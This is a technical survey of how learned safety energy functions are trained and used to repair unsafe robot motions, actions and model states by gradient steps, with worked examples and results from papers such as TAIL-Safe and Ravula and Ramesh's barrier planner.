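# Gradient-based repair of unsafe plans and outputs using learned safety energy functions

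## What it means to repair an output with a safety energy

A safety energy function is a differentiable score that is low for safe outputs of an AI system and high for unsafe ones. In recent work it is usually a neural network trained on examples of both. Because the score is differentiable, a computer can calculate how small changes to an unsafe output would affect the score, and so find which ones would make the output safer. Researchers have tried this on robot motions, on images from generative models and on the internal activations of language models.

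*Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (Ravula and Ramesh, 2026) starts with an existing planner for a seven-joint robot arm that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The planner succeeded in 70.5% of 1,000 random scenes. In another 8.7%, the arm reached the target but clipped an obstacle on the way. Moving a few points on such a path slightly might have been enough to fix it, whereas discarding the path means planning again from the start.

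Ravula and Ramesh's method repairs a robot arm's path while the planner is still building it. The planner takes a step towards the target as if the obstacle did not exist, and a separate network scores the result. If the score is unacceptable, the system moves the arm's configuration along the gradient of the score, by about the amount needed to make it acceptable, and planning continues from there. With one fixed cylinder in the way, 75.6% of plans reached the target without a collision, compared with 63.6% for the best of 35 settings of a planner that used an ordinary collision classifier. With four possible cylinder positions, the success rate was 83.8%. When the cylinder's position, height and radius all varied at random, it dropped to 33.0%, less than half the original planner's rate under matching conditions. Ravula and Ramesh attribute the drop to having too little training data for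 such a varied task, and to the planner reaching situations unlike those in the data.

### Candidate, energy and safe set

Call the output that the system can still change before using it the *candidate*, x. In the example it is a point on the arm's path. Elsewhere it may be a single action, an image, a text, or the *hidden state* of a language model, which is the vector of internal activations from which the model computes its next word. The *safety energy* E(x) gives each candidate one number. Its gradient ∇E(x) points in the direction in which that number rises fastest, so a *repair step* goes the other way:

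x_new = x − η∇E(x)

where η is the step size. Suppose a candidate has energy 0.3, the gradient there has length 2, and the system wants an energy of −0.1. For small steps the energy falls by roughly η times the squared length of the gradient, here 4η. A step size of 0.1 therefore gives the required drop of 0.4, and the candidate moves a distance of 0.2. Ravula and Ramesh set the size of each correction by this calculation, with an upper limit on η. The prediction is exact only if the energy is a straight slope, which a neural network's output seldom is.

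A candidate counts as safe if its energy is below a threshold, and all such candidates form the *learned safe set*. A designer may also require a *margin*, some extra distance inside that set, to allow for errors. Many papers use the opposite sign, giving safe candidates higher scores. Ravula and Ramesh, for example, trained their network towards +1 or higher on safe configurations and −1 or lower on collisions, with the threshold at 0. The energy in the example is the negative of their score.

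The learned safe set differs from the *safe set*, which contains the candidates that satisfy the *true constraint*. For the arm, the true constraint is that no part of it touches the cylinder. Ravula and Ramesh judged each completed plan only by this constraint, using a geometric simulator to compute the exact distance between the arm's links and the cylinder at every point of the path. In the fixed-cylinder test, 18% of the plans still collided, although the correction had been running throughout. An exact check like this is easy to write for a cylinder, but nobody has one for harmful text, where the learned energy may be the only measure available.

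### Energy-based models

The term "energy" comes from the broader family of energy-based models, which assign one number to each configuration of some variables, with low numbers for configurations that fit together. *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) describes how to get an answer from such a model. A computer fixes the observed variables, such as the pixels of a scratched photograph, and searches for the values of the remaining variables, the pixels of the restored photograph, that give the lowest energy. It can try every answer when there are only a few, but there are too many possible images for that. If the energy is smooth, it can instead follow the gradient downhill.

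This search, which the tutorial calls inference, does not change the network's weights. Training changes them to minimize a *loss*, a measure of how poorly the energy function does on the training examples. This training lowers the energy of right answers and raises the energy of wrong ones. Repair is inference that starts from a candidate another system has already produced.

Energies have arbitrary units, so an energy of 0.3 does not mean a 30% risk. LeCun and colleagues warn that the scales of two separately trained energies need not match. Turning energies into probabilities requires a sum or integral over all possible configurations, which is often impossible to compute. LeCun and colleagues also point out that a model built to pick one best answer only needs to give that answer the lowest energy, and the other energies can take any higher values. For repair, the energy must also slope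 downwards from the unsafe candidates to the safe ones, across whatever lies between, or the gradient cannot guide an unsafe candidate to a safe one.

### Rejecting, sampling again and retraining

The simplest alternative to repairing an unsafe candidate is to reject it. Rejection requires only a safety score and a threshold, but it leaves the system without an action or response unless it has a fallback.

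A system can also draw more candidates and choose among them. *EigenSafe* (2025) does this for a robot that has learned from demonstrations. At each step, the robot's control network proposes 50 actions, a learned safety score ranks them, and the robot carries out the one ranked tenth. This requires no gradient, and the robot performs only actions that the network proposed. The method therefore fails if all 50 are bad, whereas a repair step can reach an action that the network would almost never propose.

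Retraining changes the system that proposes candidates, often by penalizing a robot during training whenever it enters an unsafe state. In *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2024) object that such training achieves safety only on average and does not ensure that every state the robot visits is safe, so they correct individual actions. Retraining and repair can use the same gradient. In *Differentiable Model Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Mobility at Urban Intersections* (2026), a learned critic estimates future risk, and one backward pass through the critic and a learned traffic model computes the gradient of that risk with respect to the current action. The system takes one gradient step on the action before executing it, and also uses the gradient to train the policy that proposed the action, which changes all later decisions.

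### From potential fields to the safety index

Robotics had energies of this kind long before anyone trained them. Khatib (1986) proposed the artificial potential field as a way for robot arms and mobile robots to avoid obstacles in real time. The goal attracts the robot and obstacles repel it. Singletary, Klingebiel and colleagues (2020), in *Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields*, write out the original formulas. For a robot at position x, the attraction is

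U_att = ½K_att‖x − x_goal‖²

and the repulsion, for an obstacle at distance ρ, is

U_rep = ½K_rep(1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)²

within a radius of influence ρ₀, and zero beyond it. The robot moves against the gradient of the sum. An engineer writes every term, and no data enter.

The method can leave a robot stuck or oscillating, a well-known weakness that Singletary and colleagues show with a robot that must pass two round obstacles in a plane. The robot reached its goal when ρ₀ was 1 or 0.25. At 0.5 it got stuck at a point where attraction and repulsion cancelled out, and at 0.1 it began to oscillate.

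Later work applied the same principle to whole paths. *CHOMP* (Ratliff, Zucker and colleagues, 2009) describes a planner that accepts a first guess that runs straight through obstacles and can often use gradient descent to turn it into a path that a robot can execute. According to the journal version (2013), the planner minimizes a function that trades obstacle avoidance against smoothness. This was already repair in the full sense, although the score was written by hand.

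Distance alone is a poor energy for anything that moves fast. A car speeding towards a wall has not hit it yet, but may be past the point where braking helps, and Zhao and colleagues stress that such doomed states must get a high energy too. The *safety index*, which Changliu Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka introduced in 2014, deals with this by adding rates of change to the basic constraint. In its simplest form it is

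φ = φ₀ + kφ̇₀

where φ₀ is the required distance minus the actual distance and φ̇₀ is the speed at which φ₀ grows. Suppose a robot must keep 1 metre away from a person, is 2 metres away, and approaches at 3 metres per second. Then φ₀ is −1, which looks safe. With k = 0.5 seconds, φ is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, above the threshold of zero, and the robot must act now. By Zhao and colleagues' account, Liu and Tomizuka proved that if the robot's controls have no limits, some command can always stop the index from rising at the boundary, and that a robot which always gives such a command never leaves the safe region. Real motors have limits, so the proof does not carry over to them without further work.

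Control barrier functions developed in the same period. A *barrier function* is positive on the safe set, and a condition on its rate of change keeps the system inside that set. Singletary and colleagues proved that every potential field of Khatib's type yields a barrier function, but not every barrier function comes from such a field.

### One framework for the hand-written methods

Wei and Liu (2019), in *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions*, brought these methods together. They consider a robot whose state x changes according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command that the controller can choose. By the chain rule the energy φ then changes at the rate

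φ̇ = ∇φ·f(x) + ∇φ·g(x)u

Only the second term depends on the command. Wei and Liu split the command into a part that points along the vector ∇φ·g(x) and a part at right angles to it. The part along that vector affects the energy. The rest does not, and the robot can spend it freely on its task. Their main theorem states that four established methods all leave the free part as it was and change only the part that affects safety. They differ in when they do so and by how much:

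| Method | When it corrects the command | Size of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Potential field | Energy at or above zero | A fixed multiple of the gradient, taken in physical space |
| Sliding mode | Energy at or above zero | A fixed multiple of ∇φ·g(x), large enough that the energy always falls |
| Safe set algorithm (uses the safety index) | Energy at or above zero, if the command would not lower it fast enough | The smallest change that makes the energy fall at a set rate |
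| Barrier function | At any energy, if the command would break the limit on its rate of change | The smallest change that respects the limit, which tightens as the energy nears zero |

Wei and Liu then compared the methods in simulation, using robots ranging from a ball to a jointed arm that shared their space with a simulated person. The safe set algorithm intervened less often but more abruptly than the barrier method. A hybrid that applies the barrier method's limit only once the energy reaches zero did best on the vast majority of tests. The framework holds for any energy function, so it also describes what a controller does with a learned one, but it does not show how to find a good one.

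### When the energy comes from data

A hand-written energy requires an explicit definition of danger, which nobody can write for many systems. Ravula and Ramesh's planner works in a compressed space of seven numbers that a neural network has learned, rather than directly with joint angles, and no formula could describe the cylinder's shape in that space. But Ravula and Ramesh could label configurations as safe or colliding and let a network fit the boundary.

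The problem is harder for a robot that acts on camera images. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) aims to detect when a robot that learned a grasping task from demonstrations is about to fail. Ahmed and Begum built a digital replica of the workspace, disturbed the robot in it, and recorded about 500 attempts per task, of which about 40% failed. They used these recordings to train a network that estimates the worst safety score the robot will reach in the rest of the attempt. The energy is the negative of this estimate, and they shaped the network so that the energy is lowest at the demonstrated action and rises away from it. When the estimate approaches the danger level, the system uses the gradient to correct the action.

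Ahmed and Begum acknowledge that they gave up formal guarantees to get a method that needs no equations for the robot's motion. Their assurance is empirical and applies while objects stay within 5 centimetres and 30 degrees of their usual placement and the lighting leaves them visible. An engineer using a potential field could be wrong about where the obstacle was, but knew how the formula would behave. A learned energy adds a new source of error, because the function may be low where it should be high.

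### LeCun's proposal

The methods described so far correct a system built for some other purpose. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) instead proposes an AI that would choose all its deliberate actions by minimizing costs. The AI first generates a sequence of actions. A learned world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module assigns each state an energy. The AI then backpropagates gradients from the total cost through the world model to the actions, and adjusts the actions to lower the cost. After enough rounds of adjustment, it carries out the first action and starts again.

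The energy of a state has two parts. The *intrinsic cost* is hard-wired, and the *critic* is a trained network that predicts future intrinsic cost. LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost must not be changed by learning or from outside, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints among the things the intrinsic cost can register. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) uses "guardrail objective" to mean "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The guardrail costs apply to every state along the predicted course, so a plan that passes through a dangerous state is penalised even if it leads to a good result.

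LeCun presents such systems as safe by design, but that claim depends on the accuracy of the learned world model as well as on the costs being fixed. The costs score the states that the model predicts, so even a perfectly written guardrail can misjudge a plan if the prediction is wrong.

Whether the energy is fixed or learned, a repair is worth making only if it lowers the energy, low energy means the candidate is safe, and the result is still usable. The gradient predicts the effect of small steps only, and where it is *flat*, or too close to zero to give a usable direction, the candidate stays where it is. Whether low energy means safety depends on how closely the energy follows the true constraint in the region the repair leads to. Repaired plans can also fail at their task. At the strictest setting Ravula and Ramesh tried, which allowed no rise in energy, the system corrected 90.8% of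 the planner's steps, and the arm avoided the cylinder in 88.2% of the plans but reached its target in only 56.4%.

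## Training an energy function whose gradient points to safety

The standard losses for training a safety energy function make unsafe candidates score higher than safe ones. That is enough to detect unsafe candidates, but repair also requires the energy at those candidates to slope down toward safety, which the losses do not enforce.

### Collecting examples

A robot produces safe examples in normal operation, but collecting unsafe ones risks damage or injury, so researchers create most unsafe examples in simulation. To train the barrier in their arm planner, Ravula and Ramesh combined 100,000 motions through free space with 100,000 collision states. They also added configurations close to the obstacle's surface to sharpen the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

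Training examples near the boundary between safe and unsafe are especially valuable. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) discusses methods that train an energy function to tell real data from artificial noise. If the noise is easy to recognise, the network succeeds without learning much about the data. Similarly, a network can separate violent crashes from perfect runs without learning where a near miss becomes a collision, even though near misses are the cases a small repair could fix.

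Ahmed and Begum recorded their robot's failures in a digital replica, or twin, which had to look real because the robot works from camera images. They built it in about 20 minutes from 100 photographs, using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs. In the twin, the robot had to pick a particular sweet out of clutter or move an object into a bowl. Ahmed and Begum shifted the objects by up to 5 centimetres, turned them by up to 30 degrees, injected random noise, and used gradients to push the robot towards the edge of the safe set. Recording the attempts took two hours.

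Some methods need no recorded failures. *Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies* (2022) describes robots that choose actions by minimizing a learned energy. Training uses actions that people demonstrated as good examples and other actions as bad ones. It draws the bad examples at random or finds them by following the current energy downhill with some added noise. The downhill search finds actions whose energy is already low, and training then raises it. No robot has to carry out a bad action, but the method treats every action that nobody demonstrated as bad.

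The training examples must also resemble the inputs the energy function will score during repair. Ravula and Ramesh trained on steps recorded from their planner while it ignored obstacles. In their hardest test, where the cylinder varied at random, the average energy before correction was about 0.28, already on the unsafe side. They suggest retraining on steps recorded from the corrected planner.

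### Losses for separating safe from unsafe

The simplest choice is *binary classification*. The function σ(E) = 1/(1 + e^(−E)) turns the energy into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the candidate is unsafe. The loss, called binary cross-entropy, is

L = −mean over unsafe x of log σ(E(x)) − mean over safe x of log(1 − σ(E(x)))

The loss is small when unsafe candidates have high energies and safe ones have low energies. But σ levels off at both ends. At an energy of 12, the predicted probability that a candidate is unsafe is 0.999994, and lowering the energy to 11 reduces it by only about 0.00001. A repair should therefore follow the gradient of E rather than that of the probability. This helps only if E itself has a slope, and training does little to create one where unsafe examples already have an energy of 12, because changing their energy further can reduce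 the loss by almost nothing.

A *hinge loss* works on the energy directly and requires a gap δ on each side of the threshold:

L = mean over safe x of max(0, δ + E(x)) + mean over unsafe x of max(0, δ − E(x))

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses this loss, with the opposite sign, to train a network that recognises failures from a robot's observations. Ravula and Ramesh use it with δ = 1 and add a term for consecutive planning steps. For a step from z to z′, the extra term is

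max(0, E(z′) − (1 − α)E(z))

where α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the safety margin that one step may use up. With α = 0.2, a step that starts at an energy of −1 may end no higher than −0.8.

Ravula and Ramesh argue that a classifier's gradient is close to zero far from an obstacle and spikes at its edge, whereas an unbounded score gives useful directions throughout. Their barrier beat the best classifier by 12 percentage points, which fits this explanation. However, the two planners differed in how they used the scores as well as in the loss. The classifier's output was one term in a sum that also rewarded progress towards the target, while the barrier corrected each step separately. The hinge loss also does not guarantee a steady slope, because it is zero once every example has passed the margin, whether the energy rises steadily between the safe and unsafe examples or jumps abruptly.

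A *contrastive loss* compares candidates with one another. A widely used version, InfoNCE, takes one safe example x⁺ and N unsafe examples x₁⁻, …, x_N⁻:

L = −log [ e^(−E(x⁺)/τ) / ( e^(−E(x⁺)/τ) + Σᵢ e^(−E(xᵢ⁻)/τ) ) ]

The temperature τ sets how strongly a given difference in energy affects the loss. With τ = 1, a safe example at energy 0 and three unsafe ones at energy 2, the fraction is 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. Adding 100 to every energy would leave the loss unchanged, so InfoNCE does not set a threshold between safe and unsafe, and a developer who needs one must choose it after training. Jiang, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy*, use this loss to train an energy function on language models' hidden states.

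### Labels for dangers that lie ahead

These losses need a label for every example, and the current state alone is not enough to determine it. Like the car speeding towards a wall, a gripper that approaches a glass at the wrong angle has not broken anything yet.

Ahmed and Begum first score each step on whether the object is visible to the camera, whether the view resembles the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is close to a good grasping pose. A small network sets the weights of these three terms, because their importance changes during an attempt. For example, the gripper inevitably hides the object at the moment of grasping. With equal weights, the score classified none of the 152 successful attempts as safe. With learned weights, it classified all 152 as safe and 116 of the 118 failures as unsafe. Ahmed and Begum appear to have trained the weights on these 270 attempts, so the figures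 may overstate how well the score works on new ones.

Call the step score g_t, with the sign reversed so that it is positive when step t is unsafe. The *reach-avoid target* then works backwards from the end of the attempt:

y_t = max(g_t, γ·y_(t+1))

The final value is +1 after a failure and −1 after a success. The energy network learns to predict y_t from the state and action at step t, using squared error as its loss. The name refers to the robot's two requirements, to reach the goal and to avoid every unsafe step on the way.

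Suppose three steps score −0.8, −0.6 and +1, where the last is a dropped object and the safety threshold is 0. The average is −0.13, which looks safe despite the accident, as does the first step's own score. With γ = 1, the maximum gives all three steps a target of 1, so the network learns that the first step leads to a failure. Ahmed and Begum use γ = 0.99, which weakens the effect of distant events, but a failure 100 steps ahead still produces a target of at least 0.37, which is above the threshold.

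They tested the benefit of the long-horizon energy on deceptive states, where the step score looks fine although the attempt later fails. The long-horizon energy separated these from safe states by 0.93 standard deviations, compared with 0.29 for the step score. However, the training target is coarse because every step of a failed attempt gets a positive value, including steps before the robot did anything wrong.

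The target also depends on what the robot does afterwards. Ahmed and Begum assume that it keeps using its existing control network, so a state counts as unsafe if that network would fail from there, even if a better one could succeed. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* instead trains the long-horizon energy together with a fallback policy meant only to keep the robot safe.

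*Arrive and Survive* (2026) trains policies to reach goals safely, even when the only safety information is the moment at which an attempt failed. For each step, the method draws a random horizon and labels the step 1 if the system survives that many more steps and 0 if it fails first. A network trained on these labels with binary cross-entropy learns the probability of survival, averaged over short and long horizons. If a recording ends before the horizon without a failure, the label is also 1, which may make the estimate too optimistic.

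### An accurate classifier with a useless gradient

A classifier can be perfectly accurate without having a useful gradient, as a theorem in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) shows. The paper is about image generators that learn from the gradient of a classifier trained to tell their images from real ones, but the theorem applies to any two classes. If all safe examples lie in one closed and bounded region, all unsafe examples lie in another, and there is a gap between the two, then there is a smooth classifier that labels every example correctly and has a gradient of exactly zero at each one.

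It is easy to construct an energy function that separates safe from unsafe examples perfectly but gives no gradient for repair. The score is 0 in the safe region and 1 in the unsafe region, stays constant slightly beyond the edge of each, and rises smoothly across the rest of the gap between them. The gradient is then zero at every unsafe example, so a gradient-based repair that starts from one cannot move.

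The theorem proves only that such a classifier exists, not that training will find it. But in the 2017 paper's experiment, a classifier trained against a fixed image generator soon reached zero error. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) reports that in such an experiment the gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude within 4,000 training steps.

Ahmed and Begum found the same problem in robot safety. They trained a barrier-style network with the same architecture as TAIL-Safe's energy function, using binary cross-entropy on labels for single steps. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen unsafe example as more dangerous than a randomly chosen safe one, was 0.987. Yet 97.4% of its gradients in the unsafe region were shorter than 0.01, and corrections that followed the network's gradients succeeded only 6.9% of the time. TAIL-Safe's energy function had an AUROC of 0.999, only 1.1%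 of its gradients were that short, and its corrections succeeded every time.

AUROC could not have revealed the difference, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every energy by 1,000 would leave the AUROC unchanged but make the gradients a thousand times shorter. But short gradients alone do not explain the baseline's failures, since the correction rule rescales every gradient to the same length before taking a step. The gradients probably also pointed in poor directions, because small irregularities determine a gradient's direction where the network is almost flat.

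The two success rates are less independent than they look, because Ahmed and Begum counted a corrected action as a success if TAIL-Safe's own energy rated it as safe. TAIL-Safe's corrections follow that same energy until it reaches the safe level, so they were almost certain to pass, while the baseline's corrections were made without using it. The share of near-zero gradients does not depend on this success criterion.

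### How TAIL-Safe shapes the slope

Ahmed and Begum add a second loss that gives the energy a slope around good actions. They call the resulting shape a "bounded hill", because in their sign convention the safest action is a peak. In terms of energy it is a bowl. Let a* be the action that the robot took at state s in a successful attempt. The training procedure shifts a* by random amounts of up to 0.1 to get a nearby action a, and adds the loss

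L_hill = max(0, α‖a − a*‖ − 1 − E(s, a))

The hill loss is zero if the energy is at least α‖a − a*‖ − 1, a minimum that rises with the distance from a*. If α were 5, an action at a distance of 0.1 would need an energy of at least −0.5. This loss can only push energies up. The reach-avoid targets keep the energy low at a*, and the two together create the slope. Ahmed and Begum give the hill loss a weight of only 0.1 to keep it from moving the boundary between safe and unsafe.

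They apply it only at states from successful attempts, to avoid creating false safe regions around failures. The network must therefore extrapolate the slope to the unsafe states where most repairs begin. The slope also leads towards the robot's actions in successful attempts, so a repair makes an action more familiar, which makes it safer only to the extent that familiar actions are safe.

An energy function can also be too steep. If its gradient changes sharply between neighbouring actions, corrections jump back and forth. *Spectral normalization* prevents this by limiting the steepness of the whole network. It divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. Ahmed and Begum set the limit at 2.5 and measured a maximum slope of 2.31 across 10,000 samples. Corrections oscillated with limits above 3, and the network fitted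 the data poorly with limits below 2. Spectral normalization doesn't prevent flatness, since a completely flat function also satisfies the limit. The baseline with 97.4% near-zero gradients used it too.

In an ablation, a test that adds or removes parts of a method, Ahmed and Begum started corrections from 200 unsafe states and allowed up to 200 steps each:

| Training | Recovered | Mean gradient length | Average steps needed |
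|---|---|---|---|
| Without either addition | 20% | 0.036 | 170 |
| With spectral normalization | 35% | 0.041 | 67 |
| With spectral normalization and the hill loss | 100% | 0.802 | 2 |

Most of the improvement came with the hill loss, which made the average gradient about 20 times longer. This is better evidence for shaping than the comparison with the baseline, because the baseline also lacked the long-horizon targets.

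When the robot runs, the system computes the energy of each action that the control network proposes. If the energy is 0 or lower, the robot carries out the action unchanged. Otherwise the system repeats the step

a ← clip(a − 0.05·∇ₐE/‖∇ₐE‖)

until the energy reaches 0, or stops after ten steps. The clip function keeps the action within the arm's limits. Corrections took 2.3 steps on average, and the whole check takes 2.8 milliseconds, not counting the image processing. Ahmed and Begum also prove a lower bound on the improvement per step when the gradient is not zero.

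The strongest evidence for the method is the robot's task success rate, because TAIL-Safe's energy is not used to judge success. In simulation, with 200 attempts per condition, the robot without TAIL-Safe succeeded in 20% of attempts at picking the sweet and 23.3% at filling the bowl. On the real robot, with 50 attempts per condition, the rates were 25% and 20%. With TAIL-Safe, all four rates rose to 100%, and the robot needed fewer than one recovery per attempt on average. But 50 successes in 50 attempts are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence.

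These results hold only for disturbances within the range that Ahmed and Begum used in training. Beyond it, the camera images no longer resembled the training data, and the energy became unreliable. An ensemble of control networks could not have replaced the energy as a detector. When Ahmed and Begum trained five copies and treated disagreement between them as a sign of danger, the AUROC was 0.525, close to guessing, because the copies tended to output the same wrong action.

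On held-out data, TAIL-Safe's energy classified 0.84% of unsafe states as safe and 1.58% of safe states as unsafe. But these rates measure agreement with labels from the twin, which reproduces the scene's appearance and the arm's movements but not the physics of contact. The twin predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality. Ahmed and Begum conclude that the learned safe set may be slightly too optimistic near contact.

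### Other ways to train the slope

A developer can also put a price on gradients of the wrong length. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) picks random points z on the line between a failure example and a safe one, and adds the loss

L = mean of (‖∇E(z)‖ − λ)²

where λ is the desired length. Flat stretches and cliffs both increase this loss, so it rules out the classifier from the 2017 theorem, which is flat around every example. It sets only the length of the gradient. The direction still has to come from the labels at the two ends of the line.

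Dai and Du describe a more direct approach, *Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization*, which makes the descent part of training. The procedure starts from an initial candidate x₀, takes K steps down the energy's gradient, and compares the result with a known correct answer x*:

L = ‖x_K − x*‖²

Training adjusts the weights so that the gradient steps end closer to x*, without setting a target for the energy itself. To save computation, the method in practice backpropagates through only the last step. For safety repair, it would need a corrected version of each unsafe candidate as x*, which a recording of a failed grasp does not include.

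### Learning without unsafe examples

In *Reactive Motion Generation via Phase-varying Neural Potential Functions*, Tekden, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026) derive the energy's gradient from geometry and need only safe demonstrations. They train a generative model on a few demonstrated motions and use it to fill in the region between them. The safety energy is zero inside this region. Outside, it is based on the distance to the nearest point in the region. This distance grows steadily as one moves away from that point, so descending the energy leads straight back. They then train a network to reproduce this energy smoothly.

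The robot follows the sum of this energy and a second one that drives the task forward, and the two gradients can cancel out and leave it stuck. In simulated tests with small displacements, this happened in fewer than 1 in 100,000 cases, and a fallback that samples other actions resolved them all. The main weakness is that the energy marks everything unfamiliar as unsafe, but not a new obstacle inside the demonstrated region. Tekden and colleagues add a hand-written repulsion for obstacles.

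In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) infer a forbidden region from experts who never enter it. Suppose a skilled driver always goes around an empty-looking field, although driving across it would be faster. If the driver is otherwise choosing the best route, something must rule out the field. Their method varies an expert's actions at random and, instead of running the variations on a robot, predicts the next 24 steps with a learned model of the robot's motion. It keeps the variations that would have earned more reward than the expert did and trains the constraint network to give them a positive energy on average.

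Zhang and colleagues prove that such a variation must break the constraint somewhere if the expert is perfectly optimal and the predictions are exact. In five simulated robot tasks with learned predictions, 92% to 100% of the selected variations broke it. A network trained on the variations alone had the best average AUROC of seven versions, 0.778, but its threshold was unusable because it rated every step in a separate set of recordings as unsafe in all five tasks.

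To place the threshold, the full method adds a condition on the expert's own behaviour. Where a constraint stops an expert from earning more reward, the two gradients must balance. Leaving out the terms for the robot's motion, this means

∇r(x) = λ∇E(x)

where r is the reward, E is the energy of the constraint and λ is zero or positive. The reward's gradient therefore tells the network in which direction the energy should rise at the boundary. With this condition and related ones, the average AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.749, but the threshold let through a realistic share of steps.

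An error in the reward's gradient can now distort the learned constraint. The main experiments used the exact reward. In a further test, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a neural network r̂, which they trained in two ways. One version only had to match the reward's values. The other also had to match its gradient with respect to the robot's state and action:

L = mean of [ (r̂ − r)² + w‖∇r̂ − ∇r‖² ]

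In HalfCheetah, where a simulated running robot had to stay out of a region behind it, the second version cut average violations from 133.5 to 51.1 per 1,000 steps. With the exact reward, the average was 54.3. Violations fell in all five tasks, but the robots earned less reward in three.

Zhang and colleagues regularized the gradient of the learned reward rather than the gradient of the constraint's energy, which is the one a repair would follow. Their experiment did not involve any repair, since the learned constraint only decided which recorded steps a new control policy could learn from. The penalty also requires the true reward's gradient, which a developer who has to learn the reward would not normally have.

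## Correcting an action or plan step by step

Once a developer has trained a safety energy, the system that uses it runs a short loop. It receives a candidate x, an energy threshold and a maximum number of steps, and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute E(x). If it is at or below the threshold, use x.
2. Otherwise take a repair step, x ← x − η∇E(x).
3. Clip x to the physical limits, such as a motor's top speed.
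4. Return to 1, or switch to a fallback if the steps have run out.

A system needs a fallback, such as braking, holding still or handing control to a person, because the repair loop can use up its steps without making the candidate safe. A flat gradient leaves the candidate unchanged, and clipping can undo a repair step completely. For instance, if the steering is already at its limit and a repair step would turn it further, the clipped action may be the same as before.

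### A waypoint inside an obstacle

Suppose a robot's path has to avoid a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin, but one waypoint lies inside it, at (0.6, 0). The energy is

E(x) = max(0, 1 − |x|)²

where |x| is the distance from the centre. Inside the disc, a repair step pushes the waypoint straight outwards by 2η(1 − |x|). With η = 0.25, that is half the remaining distance to the edge. The waypoint therefore moves to 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and so on, and never reaches the edge. After ten steps it is still inside, at 0.9996.

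The steps shrink because the gradient falls to zero at the disc's edge. Adding a margin lets the waypoint cross the edge. If the designer sets a target radius of 1.1, the energy becomes max(0, 1.1 − |x|)², and the waypoint leaves the disc in three steps, moving to 0.85, 0.975 and 1.0375. The loop can stop there if its threshold is 0.01, the new energy at the disc's edge.

This energy matches the true constraint exactly, and its gradient points the right way everywhere except at the centre, where all directions are equally good. With a learned energy, the margin must also be large enough to cover the network's errors in locating the boundary.

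### Choosing the size of a step

In the example without a margin, η = 0.5 would bring the waypoint to the edge in one step. With η = 2 it would land at 2.2, which is safe but a long detour. A step is sure to lower the energy if η is below 2/L, where the *curvature* L is how fast the gradient changes as the candidate moves. Along the waypoint's line the curvature is 2, so any η below 1 works. For a neural network, L is usually unknown and varies from place to place, so developers tend to find η by trial.

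A *normalized* step, like those in TAIL-Safe's correction loop, divides the gradient by its own length, so the candidate always moves by exactly η, however steep or shallow the energy is. Ahmed and Begum chose steps of 0.05 over 0.01 and 0.1. Steps of 0.05 would bring the waypoint from 0.6 to the edge in eight moves, even without a margin. But a fixed step length also limits how far a repair can reach. Ten steps of 0.05 cover at most 0.5, so TAIL-Safe's loop cannot repair an action more than 0.5 from the learned safe set.

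Many planners use Adam, an optimizer best known for training neural networks. It uses running averages of recent gradients to scale the step separately for each coordinate, which helps when the energy is steep in some directions and shallow in others.

### Staying close to the original

A repair should change the candidate no more than necessary, because the original usually served some purpose. One way to achieve this is to add a penalty for moving away from the original candidate x₀, and to minimize

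‖x − x₀‖² + wE(x)

where the weight w sets how much safety counts. In the disc example without a margin, the minimum lies at (0.6 + w)/(1 + w). That is 0.8 for w = 1, 0.96 for w = 9 and 0.996 for w = 99, so no finite weight gets the waypoint out of the disc. With the target radius of 1.1, a weight of 4 puts the waypoint exactly on the edge, and larger weights put it outside.

Distance from the original is a crude measure for a complicated plan, since a small change can make a path undrivable. *A Collaborative Multi-Modality Interaction for VLA-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a driving system that generates several paths of eight waypoints each and refines them with a method like CHOMP. One cost term keeps each path close to those that the generator considers likely. Another measures risk on a map built from detected objects and the road layout. The system also penalizes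 sharp curves, then chooses the path with the lowest total cost.

### From one action to a whole plan

Repairing each waypoint separately can leave a path unsafe. Suppose a path has waypoints inside the disc at (−0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0). With the margin, the loop pushes them apart to (−1.0375, 0) and (1.0375, 0). Both are now safe, but the straight line between them still runs through the middle of the disc. The energy therefore has to score the path between the waypoints as well.

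In addition, a robot does not choose its waypoints directly. It chooses actions, and each action changes every later state. Let a *dynamics model* F predict the next state from the current one, s_(t+1) = F(s_t, a_t), and let J be the sum of the energies of all predicted states. By the chain rule, the gradient of J with respect to the action at time t is

∇J = Σ_(k>t) (∂s_k/∂a_t)ᵀ ∇E(s_k)

Each term measures how the action would change a later state and how that change would affect the state's energy. As in LeCun's proposal, backpropagating through the model gives all these gradients at once.

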